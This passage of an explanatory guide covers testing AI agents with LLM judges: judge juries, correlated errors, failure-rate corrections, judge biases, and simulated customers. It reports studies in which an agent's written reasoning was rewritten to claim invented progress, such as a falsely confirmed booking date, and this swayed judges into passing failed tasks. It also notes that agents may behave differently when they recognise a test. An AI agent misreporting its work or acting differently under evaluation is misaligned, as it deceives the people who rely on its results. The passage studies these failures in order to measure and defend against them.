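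The evidence is weak for Zhuge and colleagues' further suggestion that their judge could be more useful than an average human expert working alone. The judge beat the average expert on all three coding agents only when it had hand-collected records of the agents' steps, which are nearly impossible to get in practice. Without those records, it did slightly worse than the average expert on two of the three. One expert was also much further from the final consensus than the other two, which made the average easier to beat.

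The savings are much clearer. The experts spent 86.5 hours on the job, while the judge agent took about two hours and cost $31. The plain judge took 11 minutes and cost $30. The coding agents ran on GPT-4o and none fully completed more than one task, so the exact figures are now mostly of historical interest. But a newer model would still need access to the billing system to find the July payment.

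### ProofAgent Harness and its three jurors

The transcript contains everything relevant to whether the remark about regret broke the gym's rule, but reasonable people could read the rule differently, so more evidence wouldn't settle the question. Asking several judges can at least show that the answer is open to dispute.

*ProofAgent Harness*, by Bousetouane (2026), describes an open-source tool that puts a jury of this kind at the end of a full test. First, a "planner" reads a description of the agent's role and goal, works out its domain and chooses traps from a library. Each trap is a short file that describes an attack and what would count as passing or failing. According to ProofAgent's documentation, the library has 183 traps in 11 families, including social engineering, invented facts and misuse of tools. The planner can also arrange for later messages to exploit earlier ones. For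 example, the gym member might get the agent to agree that surprise charges are unfair, then cite that agreement several turns later to demand a refund.

A "conductor" then holds the conversation, adapting each planned attack to what the agent has said so far. It notes possible defects, such as a claim to have used a tool when no tool call appears, but doesn't score anything.

After the conversation, three jurors read the whole transcript. The "rigorous" juror applies strict standards, the "lenient" one gives credit for partial progress and good intentions, and the "contrarian" one looks for hidden weaknesses. Each gives a score from 0 to 10 on five metrics: task success, resistance to hallucination, safety, following instructions and resistance to manipulation. Each also marks every turn as a pass, an "unanchored" pass, a soft failure, a failure or not applicable, with evidence from the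 transcript. This turn-by-turn audit is probably the most useful part of the design, because a person who doubts a score can go straight to the turn behind it.

The jurors still depend on the information the developer provides. The tool accepts agents that return only text, and with such an agent the jurors couldn't tell whether the gym's email had been sent. If the developer doesn't supply context such as the agent's instructions, the tool caps the score for following instructions at 5. That cap can lower an average of five metrics by a full point, even if the agent hasn't changed.

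For each metric, the tool calculates the spread, which is the highest score minus the lowest. In the default mode, called Delphi, a spread of more than 2 points triggers a second vote, in which each juror reads the others' reasons and scores again. A stricter "debate" mode allows several rounds, and an "independent" mode has no second vote. The metric's final score is the median, and its confidence is

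C = 1 − (highest score − lowest score) / 10

Suppose the jurors give the gym agent 8, 7 and 3 for following instructions, and the 3 comes from the contrarian juror, which noticed the missing email. With a threshold of 2, they vote again and give 7, 7 and 5:

| | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 8, 7, 3 | 7, 7, 5 |
| Spread | 5 | 2 |
| Median | 7 | 7 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 0.8 |
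| Median minus lowest score | 4 | 2 |

The agent's score hasn't changed, but the reported confidence is now much higher. "Confidence" here measures only how closely the jurors agree. If three jurors all overlooked the email and gave the agent an 8, the confidence would be 1.

The tool records dissent when a juror's score is far enough below the median, but it uses the scores from after the second vote. If "far enough" meant more than 3 points, the tool would have recorded dissent after the first vote but not after the second. The tool also saves a log of the consensus process, where readers can look for the disagreement.

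By default, the agent's overall score is the plain average of the five medians. The tool also issues a "plateau" warning if the medians' standard deviation σ is below one threshold and their average μ is above another, because high and unusually similar medians could mean that the attacks were weak or that the jurors weren't distinguishing between metrics. For example, medians of 9, 9, 9, 8.5 and 9 have an average of 8.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so illustrative thresholds of 0.3 for σ and 8.5 for μ would produce a warning. This check is sensible and takes little computation, but it would also flag a really good agent and would miss overgenerous scores that ranged from 7 to 10.

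### Do jurors learn from each other or just converge?

All three jurors have read the same transcript, so a second vote can't add new observations of the agent. It can still help if one juror points out something the others overlooked. If the contrarian juror is right about the email, the other two should probably lower their scores a lot. If it has misread the transcript, it should raise its score to 7 or 8. The second-vote scores of 7, 7 and 5 don't fit either case well. They would make more sense if the jurors agreed on the facts but disagreed about how serious the fault was. In that case, the original spread was useful information, and the second vote hid some of it.

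Bousetouane doesn't report whether second votes make the scores more accurate. Related experiments give some reason to doubt that they do, although those experiments used questions with known answers instead of agent transcripts.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of AI judges read a debate about a scientific claim, vote and then deliberate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Accuracy was this low because the researchers had given about half of the judges a false belief at the start, so the results are better evidence of how judges influence each other than of how accurate an ordinary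 jury would be.

In panels of seven copies of the same model, minority judges who were right also gave up the correct answer more often (16.5% of the time) than those who were wrong adopted it (8.6%). In panels that mixed models from several companies, the figures were 11% and 28%, and deliberation raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

ProofAgent Harness normally uses one model for the planner, the conductor and all three jurors. The jurors' personas are supposed to provide variety, but it isn't clear how much they do. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models personas such as "strict" and "lenient" and had them mark answers as correct or incorrect. The personas changed the best judges' accuracy by only about half a percentage point, and debate between judges lowered accuracy in every setup tested. Personas may matter more in scoring a long conversation, which leaves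 more room for interpretation.

Some jurors would also change their scores without hearing from anyone. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five copies of GPT-4o to reconsider exam questions on which they had disagreed. The copies changed 37% of their answers without seeing anything from the others. Seeing the others' full reasoning made individual answers more accurate, but the majority vote was no more accurate than after private reconsideration, and the exchange used 57% more tokens.

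ProofAgent could run the same comparison by having some jurors score again without reading the others' reasons. If their scores converged just as much, the discussion would not be causing the convergence. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) also reports that deliberating agents can lose facts and points of view as they converge, so the jurors might stop mentioning the missing email.

### How many opinions does a jury contain?

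Judges that vote without discussion face no pressure to conform, but they can still make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, the panel is worth roughly this many independent votes:

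n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. They were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on about 9% of those. Equally accurate judges with independent errors would almost never be unanimously wrong.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. But you need human labels to find out which judge is best, so using one judge won't suit everyone. Panels can also do better than any of their members, as in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, where a panel of 21 judge configurations outperformed every individual judge even though it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

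*SynthAVE* also measured how correlated the judges' mistakes were. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new prompt to the same family helped much less than adding a new family. If ProofAgent's three jurors had a correlation of 0.53, they would be worth about 1.5 independent votes. The real number could be higher or lower, but a developer who wants three opinions should probably start with three different models.

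### Can a small model run the whole test?

Bousetouane compared a strong harness with a small one on agents in four domains. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.5 and others on Claude Opus 4.7. In the strong harness, each of these models tested the agents that ran on the other, with GPT-4.1 stepping in when a provider's filters blocked a security-related scoring call. In the small harness, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on a local machine did everything. Each test had 25 adversarial turns and used the debate mode. These are the median overall scores:

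| Domain | Agent's model | Strong harness | Small harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical triage | GPT-5.5 | 7.8 | 7.4 | −0.4 |
| Privacy and security | GPT-5.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 | +0.2 |
| Code generation | GPT-5.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| Customer support | GPT-5.5 | 6.6 | 9.0 | +2.4 |
| Medical triage | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.6 | 8.4 | −0.2 |
| Privacy and security | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.0 | 8.8 | −0.2 |
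| Code generation | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.8 | 9.0 | +0.2 |
| Customer support | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.0 | 7.8 | −0.2 |

Seven of the eight pairs differ by at most 0.4 points. Bousetouane concludes that a well-designed process can make up for much of a small model's weakness, and recommends using a small harness for routine testing and a strong one for certification, high-risk domains and disputed results.

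The scores agree closely, but they all lie in a fairly narrow range. A harness that gave every agent 8.4 would have come within 0.4 points of the strong harness on four of the eight. With so few results, the outlier also has a large effect on the correlation between the two columns, which is about 0.95 without it and 0.32 with it.

The scores for individual metrics agree less well. Of the ten pairs of medians, five for each agent model, eight differ by at least half a point. For the GPT-5.5 agents, the small harness gave 8.5 for following instructions and the strong one gave 7.0. Differences like these can partly cancel out in an overall score. Developers need the individual metrics to know what to fix, so this disagreement is a limitation of the small harness.

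Some of the differences may be noise. According to ProofAgent's documentation, users should expect scores to vary by about half a point with Anthropic's models, which is more than the gap in seven of the eight pairs of overall scores.

Bousetouane works at both the University of Chicago and ProofAgent.ai. ProofAI LLC, the company behind the tool, supported the research and owns its copyright, and it benefits if people believe the tool works well with cheap models. Anyone can inspect and rerun the code, which helps, but the experiment includes no human verdicts on the transcripts.

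### Why agreement doesn't show that either harness is right

If both harnesses scored the gym's transcript without access to the billing system, neither could find the July payment, and both could give the agent the same high score for task success. The two harnesses in Bousetouane's experiment also shared their library of traps, their personas and their definitions of the metrics. A mistake in any of these could bias both scores in the same direction.

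In the four cases Bousetouane describes in detail, the strong harness rescored the transcript that the small one had produced. This is a good way to compare jurors, because they score the same agent behaviour. But it can't reveal a failure that the small model's attacks never provoked.

*Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a follow-up that uses the same tool, has experts write the traps, personas and scoring rules in advance so that the experts don't have to review every run. This should reduce mistakes in the scoring rules. Somebody still has to check whether the jurors apply those rules correctly by comparing their verdicts with an independent answer.

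When two harnesses disagree about the same transcript, at least one score is wrong, but you can't tell which from the scores alone. In the customer-support case with the 2.4-point gap, the conductor asked the agent to write a short scene in which a support worker gives in to pressure and confirms a customer's card details. In the agent's scene, the worker says a renewal will be charged to "the Amex on file". The small harness treated this as harmless fiction, found no failures and gave the agent 9.0. The strong harness found four soft failures because the story repeated protected billing information, and gave the agent 6.6.

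Bousetouane treats the strong harness as right, and it may well be, but the answer depends partly on whether the customer's account had an Amex on file. If it did, the agent leaked a private detail inside a story. If the agent made the card up, it may still have broken a rule by writing the scene, but it didn't reveal the customer's card. Checking the account record would settle which of these happened, but a third vote wouldn't.

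## How often is the judge wrong?

An account record can settle one disputed verdict, but to find out how often a judge is wrong, a developer needs the right answers for a whole sample of transcripts. For most criteria, no record contains those answers, so people have to read the transcripts and label them.

### Comparing verdicts with human labels

Suppose the gym wants to know how well its judge applies the rule that the agent may make only one offer to a member who wants to leave. Staff label 300 transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts:

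| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff say the agent broke the rule | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Staff say the agent kept the rule | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of real failures the judge flags, which is 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of acceptable conversations it passes, which is 190 out of 200, or 0.95. Missed failures lower sensitivity, and false alarms lower specificity.

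The judge and the staff agree on 270 transcripts, or 90%, but they would agree on many of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement you'd expect if the staff and the judge each gave verdicts at random, at their usual rates. The staff fail a third of the transcripts and the judge fails 30%, so by chance both would fail the same transcript 10% of the time and both would pass it 46.7% of the time. That makes p_e 0.567 and kappa 0.77. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers conventionally call values above 0.6 "substantial".

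Raw agreement is especially misleading when failures are rare. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with tools and images, used one judge to check whether the simulated user had behaved properly. This judge agreed with a human labeller on 77 of 100 transcripts, but the kappa was only 0.14. The labeller had passed 90 of the transcripts, so a judge that passed all of them would have agreed more often.

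Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If the gym's judge read 1,500 transcripts containing 100 failures and erred at the same rates as before, its raw agreement would rise to 94%, but its kappa would fall to 0.61. For this reason, sensitivity and specificity are more useful than raw agreement or kappa alone.

A judge's score on one kind of material also doesn't reliably predict its score on another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three sets of answers to chatbot questions. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, which records experts' preferences between two answers, and the second-lowest on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

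The paper's main result is that raw agreement on MT-Bench is 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. If chance agreement is about a third, as the paper estimates, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but the reported kappa is about 0.48. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

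### From flags to a failure rate

The gym now runs the judge on 1,500 new test conversations, and it flags 150 of them, or 10%. The agent's failure rate is probably lower than that. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

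With the gym's numbers this is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.05 / 0.75, which is 6.7%.

So about 100 of the 1,500 conversations are real failures. The judge catches 80 of these and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the 1,400 acceptable conversations, which adds 70 false alarms. Even at that low rate, nearly half of the 150 flags are wrong, because acceptable conversations outnumber failures 14 to 1.

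This judge overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below 20% and understates it when the true rate is higher. If the true rate were 50%, the judge would flag only 42.5% of conversations as failures.

The corrected figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11% by Lee and colleagues' formula. Roughly three quarters of the variance comes from the specificity, which the gym estimated from only 200 conversations. Running the judge on ten times as many new conversations would barely narrow the interval, but labelling additional acceptable conversations would narrow it a lot. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, perhaps ten conversations of each kind, and using the results to decide how to divide the rest of the labelling budget between the two kinds.

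The correction applies only to the overall rate. It doesn't show the gym which 70 flags are false, so anyone who plans to act on individual flags still has to read them.

### When the correction makes things worse

The formula holds only if the judge errs at the same rates on the new conversations as on the labelled ones. Suppose the gym updates its agent, and the new version writes friendlier goodbyes, which the judge sometimes mistakes for a second offer. The true failure rate is still 6.7%, but the judge's specificity has fallen to 0.90, so it flags 14.7% of conversations. With the old error rates, the formula gives an estimated failure rate of 12.9%, almost twice the true one.

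The raw rate rose by 4.7 points and the corrected rate by 6.2, because the correction divides any change in the judge's errors by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's index, or J. The gym's judge has a J of 0.75, so the correction enlarges the error by only about a third. With a J of 0.25, it would multiply the error by four.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured how often judges are wrong about coding agents' work. Three judges read repairs that 35 agents had made to 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified, without running the code, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of the projects' own tests. The judges' error rates varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Sol accepted from 2% to 69% of an agent's failed repairs, depending on the agent. All three judges tended to accept more of the stronger agents' failed repairs, presumably because those repairs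 looked more convincing.

Li then took 20 pairs of successive versions, such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, and estimated how much each new version had improved. Estimates from the raw verdicts were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error to 19.5 points, and the error grew in 59 of 60 cases. The judges were weak, with J typically between 0.19 and 0.38, so some of this increase would happen even if their errors didn't depend on the agent. But in simulations where the errors didn't depend on the agent, the correction multiplied the error by only about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

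Li treated the test results as the right answer, but the tests are imperfect too. GPT-5.5 reviewed fixes that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted. It could see the official fix but not the test result, and it disputed 23% of these failures. It didn't dispute them more often for stronger agents, so bad tests probably don't explain the pattern.

A reused correction can even rank two models in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where one model was 4.8 points more accurate than another on biology questions. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put the more accurate model 12.7 points behind, and a correction shared between the two models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. A method that used labels from each model's own answers got the order right but exaggerated the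 gap to about 15 points. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and treating any large difference between the values as a warning.

Sometimes a judge and a reference disagree because they measure different things. Li also had judges score customer-service conversations from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. On the retail tasks, a check of the final database showed GPT-4o doing 9 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o almost 18 points ahead. The written policy told agents not to call a tool and message the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and nearly a third of GPT-6 Sol's reasons for rejecting Claude's successful conversations mentioned it. The database check doesn't test for violations of the rule. Whether the rejections that cited it were errors depends on whether the company cares about the rule.

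Judges are much better at telling good agents from bad ones than at choosing between similar ones. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared 25 agent configurations from six providers on τ²-bench. The main judge's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by actual task success. But when two agents' success rates were within 10 percentage points, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for wider gaps. A developer deciding whether to release an update is usually comparing two similar agents.

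### Does a judge prefer its own family?

Many developers judge an agent with the same model that runs it, or with a closely related one. It is hard to measure whether this matters, since the judge may prefer a strong model's answers because they are better.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge pairs of answers to 194 prompts. A model could judge answers from its own family, but not ones it had written. The researchers took one family's answers at a time and compared the judges, and every family got more support from its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Measuring only how much more each judge favoured its own family than the others is misleading, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. By that measure, Qwen looks heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi looks neutral.

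The models in that study date from 2024. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a task with no writing style to recognise. Each model picked 20 story elements from a list of 200, and all ten models scored the selections. The models' preference for their own selections disappeared once the analysis accounted for how good the selections were and how strict each judge was.

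These results may be compatible, because a list of story elements removes a cue linked to the family effect. Awuni and colleagues found that judges tended to favour text that was more predictable to them, and that this accounted statistically for about 61% of the effect.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was "your own" or came from "another language model". The label changed scores by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not it was true, and all ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own. Developers should hide the name of the agent's model from the judge, since doing so has no drawback.

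Bodhwani and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as judges of agent transcripts. The gap between the judges' scores was 0.75 points wider, out of 7, for agents that ran on Claude than for other agents. They call this self-preference by the Claude judge, but the same number would result if GPT-5.5 were too harsh on Claude agents. Either way, the effect left the ranking almost unchanged but could easily push an agent across a pass mark.

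### Length, order and wording

Early studies found that judges favoured long answers, but among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was never above 0.011. That result shows only that longer answers didn't win more often in an existing collection. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers on purpose, which is a better test of whether length itself sways a judge. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama judges preferred the padded versions, a Claude judge mildly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. Because the effect varies between judges, developers have to test the particular judge they use.

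Some judges that compare two answers are strongly affected by the order in which they see them. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, swapping the answers reversed 55.4% of the verdicts. Norman and colleagues found much smaller effects in most newer models, but Qwen 3 8B was one of the exceptions. It gave almost identical verdicts when it repeated a test, with a reliability of 0.992, but many of those verdicts were invalid because it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

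Most agent tests score one transcript at a time, which avoids this problem. But *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem, in which judges favour scores at certain places in the rubric's list of options. When one prompt covers several criteria, their order also changes the scores. For most models, averaging over a few random orders of the options reduced the resulting error.

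The evidence is mixed on how much a prompt's wording affects the judge's verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two prompts with the same meaning produced different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases. That rate is alarming, but the sample is tiny. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) changed the judge's prompt and got the same verdict on 92% of 299 conversations. Neither figure separates the effect of wording from the variation that occurs when a judge repeats the task with the same prompt.

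*JudgeSense* (2026) separates the effect of rewording from a judge's ordinary variation between runs by comparing each of 25 judges with its own repeated verdicts. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with graded scores and by at most 0.057 on the others. This is a reason to ask a judge for pass or fail instead of a score out of ten.

### Verdicts swayed by the agent's own words

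A transcript contains both the agent's actions and its description of them. An agent that praises its own work may get a better verdict for the same work.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this on 800 records of agents using websites. The researchers rewrote the agent's written reasoning but left its actions and the screenshots unchanged. In one record, the agent had to book a hotel from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. The judge noticed the mistake when it read the original reasoning, but passed the agent when it read a version claiming that the system had confirmed the correct date.

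Inventing progress like this worked best, raising the share of failed tasks that GPT-4o accepted by 20 to 30 percentage points. Merely sounding confident typically raised it by 5 to 10 points. Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the effect of invented progress from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.

These fabrications were deliberate, and ordinary agents may mislead judges less. In a randomised test, Li showed judges a code repair either alone or with the agent's real closing message. The message changed the rate at which judges accepted failed repairs by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The judges were also newer than most of those in *Gaming the Judge*. These results offer only limited reassurance, because developers who train or tune an agent against a judge's scores reward any wording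 that raises them.

A developer can check a particular judge by removing the agent's words from the transcript. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares verdicts on the full transcript, a version without the agent's closing message, and a version with only the user's requests and the tools' outputs. If the agent passes only when its own description of its work is present, a person should read that transcript.

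Letting the judge gather its own evidence, as Zhuge and colleagues did, doesn't fully solve this. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave such judges one plainly worded hint about the verdict. The hint overturned many correct verdicts for every judge model and on all five datasets, even though the judges could inspect everything the agent had done. They often kept investigating, but looked for evidence to support the hint. The commercial models changed their verdicts more when they investigated more. It is therefore better to leave the first verdict out of the prompt when asking a judge for a second opinion.

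### When people disagree about the right answer

All of these calculations treat human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues say they assume that people agree or have a procedure for resolving disagreements.

How well people agree depends heavily on the question. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), labellers decided which subgoal each step of a computer task served and whether the step made progress, and their kappas ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. Awuni and colleagues had three labellers judge which of two chatbot answers was better. They excluded one for poor quality, and the other two reached a kappa of only 0.48. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of teams of agents, four experts looked for invented values in long transcripts and reached 0.40.

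On that last question, the judge had a kappa of 0.71 with the experts' majority vote. This doesn't mean the judge was better than an expert, because a majority vote smooths out individual quirks. One expert compared with the majority of the others might also have scored well above 0.40. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for harmful patterns in chatbot replies, makes a fairer comparison. Its judge had a kappa of 0.71 with individual people, who had a kappa of 0.76 with each other.

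Mistakes in the labels can make a good judge look much worse than it is. Suppose the gym's judge were perfect, but the staff wrongly marked 5% of acceptable conversations as failures. Among 1,500 conversations with 100 real failures, the staff would label 170 as failures, 70 of them wrongly. The judge would flag only the 100 real ones, so its measured sensitivity would be 59%.

People also change their minds about what counts as a failure. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners use a tool for building judges and checking them against the user's own grades. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to revise those criteria. The researchers called this "criteria drift".

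This could easily happen at the gym. A member of staff might accept the remark that most people who leave regret it by the summer, then see thirty similar remarks and decide that they count as a second attempt at persuasion. The early labels then follow a different rule from the late ones, and no judge can match both. The sensible response is to treat the first batch as practice, settle the rubric, and then label everything again. That roughly doubles the work for the first batch, but otherwise the staff can't tell the judge's errors from their own change of mind.

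Labels can also be consistent but measure the wrong thing. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate their satisfaction with 150 customer-service conversations. The raters agreed well with each other, and two model judges closely reproduced their ratings. But the agent had failed the customer's task in 23 of the 40 conversations that the raters found satisfying. That failure rate, 57.5%, is almost exactly the rate for the whole sample. A company could therefore find excellent agreement between a judge and these raters without learning whether its agent works.

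### Which remedies help

Asking the judge about one criterion at a time seems to help, mostly because it encourages narrow questions. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a judge decided whether an agent had carried out a request, approved it, refused it or done nothing. Its kappa with human labels was 0.97 on 50 cases. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) had a judge assess each subgoal of a task separately and reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92, although it counted ambiguous cases as agreement. Neither result shows that the same judge would have done worse if asked all the questions in one prompt. But separate prompts do prevent the order of the criteria from affecting the scores.

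Splitting the judge's task too finely can make its verdicts less accurate. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, a judge that assessed each step separately agreed with people less than a judge that read the whole record, mainly because the step-by-step judge was too lenient. False alarms also add up across criteria. If an agent has to meet five criteria, and each verdict has a specificity of 0.95 with independent errors, the test will wrongly fail 23% of the conversations that meet all five.

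Using a judge from a different developer than the agent's model is an easy precaution against family preference. Combining judges from several developers is less dependable, because the judges often make the same mistakes. Bodhwani and colleagues averaged four judges from two developers and got the same 31% error on close pairs as the best single judge. Declining to choose when the gap was within the noise worked better, reducing the error to 15% on the remaining pairs.

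Li's results show that a panel can help when its judges have different biases. On τ-bench, some judges favoured Claude and another favoured GPT-4o, so requiring three of the four judges to accept a conversation cancelled most of the distortion. On SWE-bench, where all the judges were too generous to strong agents, a majority vote was no better than a typical single judge.

The most important remedy is for people to label new transcripts regularly. Some monitoring tools have the judge rescore a fixed set of labelled examples. This can reveal that a provider has changed the judge model, but not that the judge misreads a new agent, because none of the examples come from that agent. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend a new check whenever the judge, the simulated user or the range of agents changes, or when two candidates have similar scores.

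The safest way to compare two versions that perform similarly is to label the results of both on the same random sample of tasks. The judge then adds very little precision. When Li used the projects' own tests to label 80 tasks, adding the judge narrowed the 95% intervals for the difference between two coding agents from 14.9 points wide to 14.2.

Relabelling also has to include transcripts that the judge passed. Reading the gym's 150 flagged conversations would expose the 70 false alarms, but none of the 20 missed failures. Those are among the 1,350 conversations the judge passed, and a random sample of 100 of those would contain only one or two missed failures.

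## Does the agent behave in the test as it would in real use?

With accurate labels, the gym knows how its agent treated simulated members. The agent may treat real members differently, for two reasons that need separate remedies. Simulated members may not act like real people, which would make the test conversations easier or harder than real ones. The agent may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

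### Simulated customers are polite and well prepared

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, using the same written briefs as the benchmark's simulated customers. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, completing up to 77.8%.

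The conversations differed in ways that help explain the gap, and Zhou and colleagues call the simulated ones an "easy mode" for agents. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o, playing the customer, would often give a full name, an email address and an order number at once, where a person might ask for "help with a return under Sarah" and leave the agent to find out the rest. People also complained more when things went wrong, while GPT-4o more often suggested trying something else.

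Participants' mistakes probably also explain part of the gap. τ-bench passes an agent only if the final database matches the expected one exactly, so the agent fails if a participant misreads the brief and returns the wrong item. Real customers can't make this mistake because they have no brief. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) read 45 failed τ-bench conversations between an agent and a human participant, and blamed the participant alone for 62% of them. The 63.6% therefore probably understates how well the agent would serve real customers, but it's hard to know by how much.

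Seshadri and colleagues also found that a simulator can match the average success rate but still get the details wrong. They chose 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty, from tasks that a GPT-4o agent had never completed in five simulated runs to tasks it had always completed. The simulated average was 50% by design. When the users were American speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time.

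The results differed much more at individual levels of simulated success. Across all the American participants, the agent completed 31% of attempts at tasks it had never completed with the simulator, and only 39% of attempts at tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs. Luck may explain some of the first difference, because an agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task has a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row. That kind of luck explains the second difference less easily, although there were only three tasks at each level.

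The simulator predicted the agent's performance less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 39.4% of them overall and 33.4% of those aged 55 or over, though that older group had only 22 people. A company that looked only at the simulated average would not see that its agent served these customers worse.

Making simulators more lifelike is difficult. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prompt of one simulator, GPT-5 mini, to correct the differences they had found. Some of its behaviour moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. Four models trained specifically to imitate people or play roles did no better than the general-purpose ones, and one of the four sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

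They advise comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The gym could do this in an afternoon with staff who didn't build the agent, although staff aren't typical members.

### When the simulated customer makes the agent fail

A simulated customer can also fail to follow its brief. Suppose the online shop's brief tells it to exchange a kettle for a smaller one and, if the smaller one is out of stock, to accept only a refund to the card. The smaller kettle is out of stock, so the agent offers a card refund or store credit. The simulated customer picks store credit, and the agent issues it. The harness then finds no card refund in the database and records a failure by the agent, even though the agent did what the customer asked.

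Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations between agents and simulated customers. They blamed the agent alone for 22 of the failures and the simulated customer alone for 18.

The choice of simulator can therefore change an agent's score a lot. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept the same GPT-5.5 agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and changed only the model that played the customer. They also had a judge check whether each simulated customer had followed its brief:

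| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate | Conversations in which the simulator kept to its brief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 59.9% |

On the retail tasks alone, the agent's success rate ranged from 58.8% to 88.6% depending on the simulator. A developer who changed the simulator while updating the agent could easily mistake this gap for an improvement in the agent. Each simulator attempted each task only once, so differences of a few points in the table may be noise.

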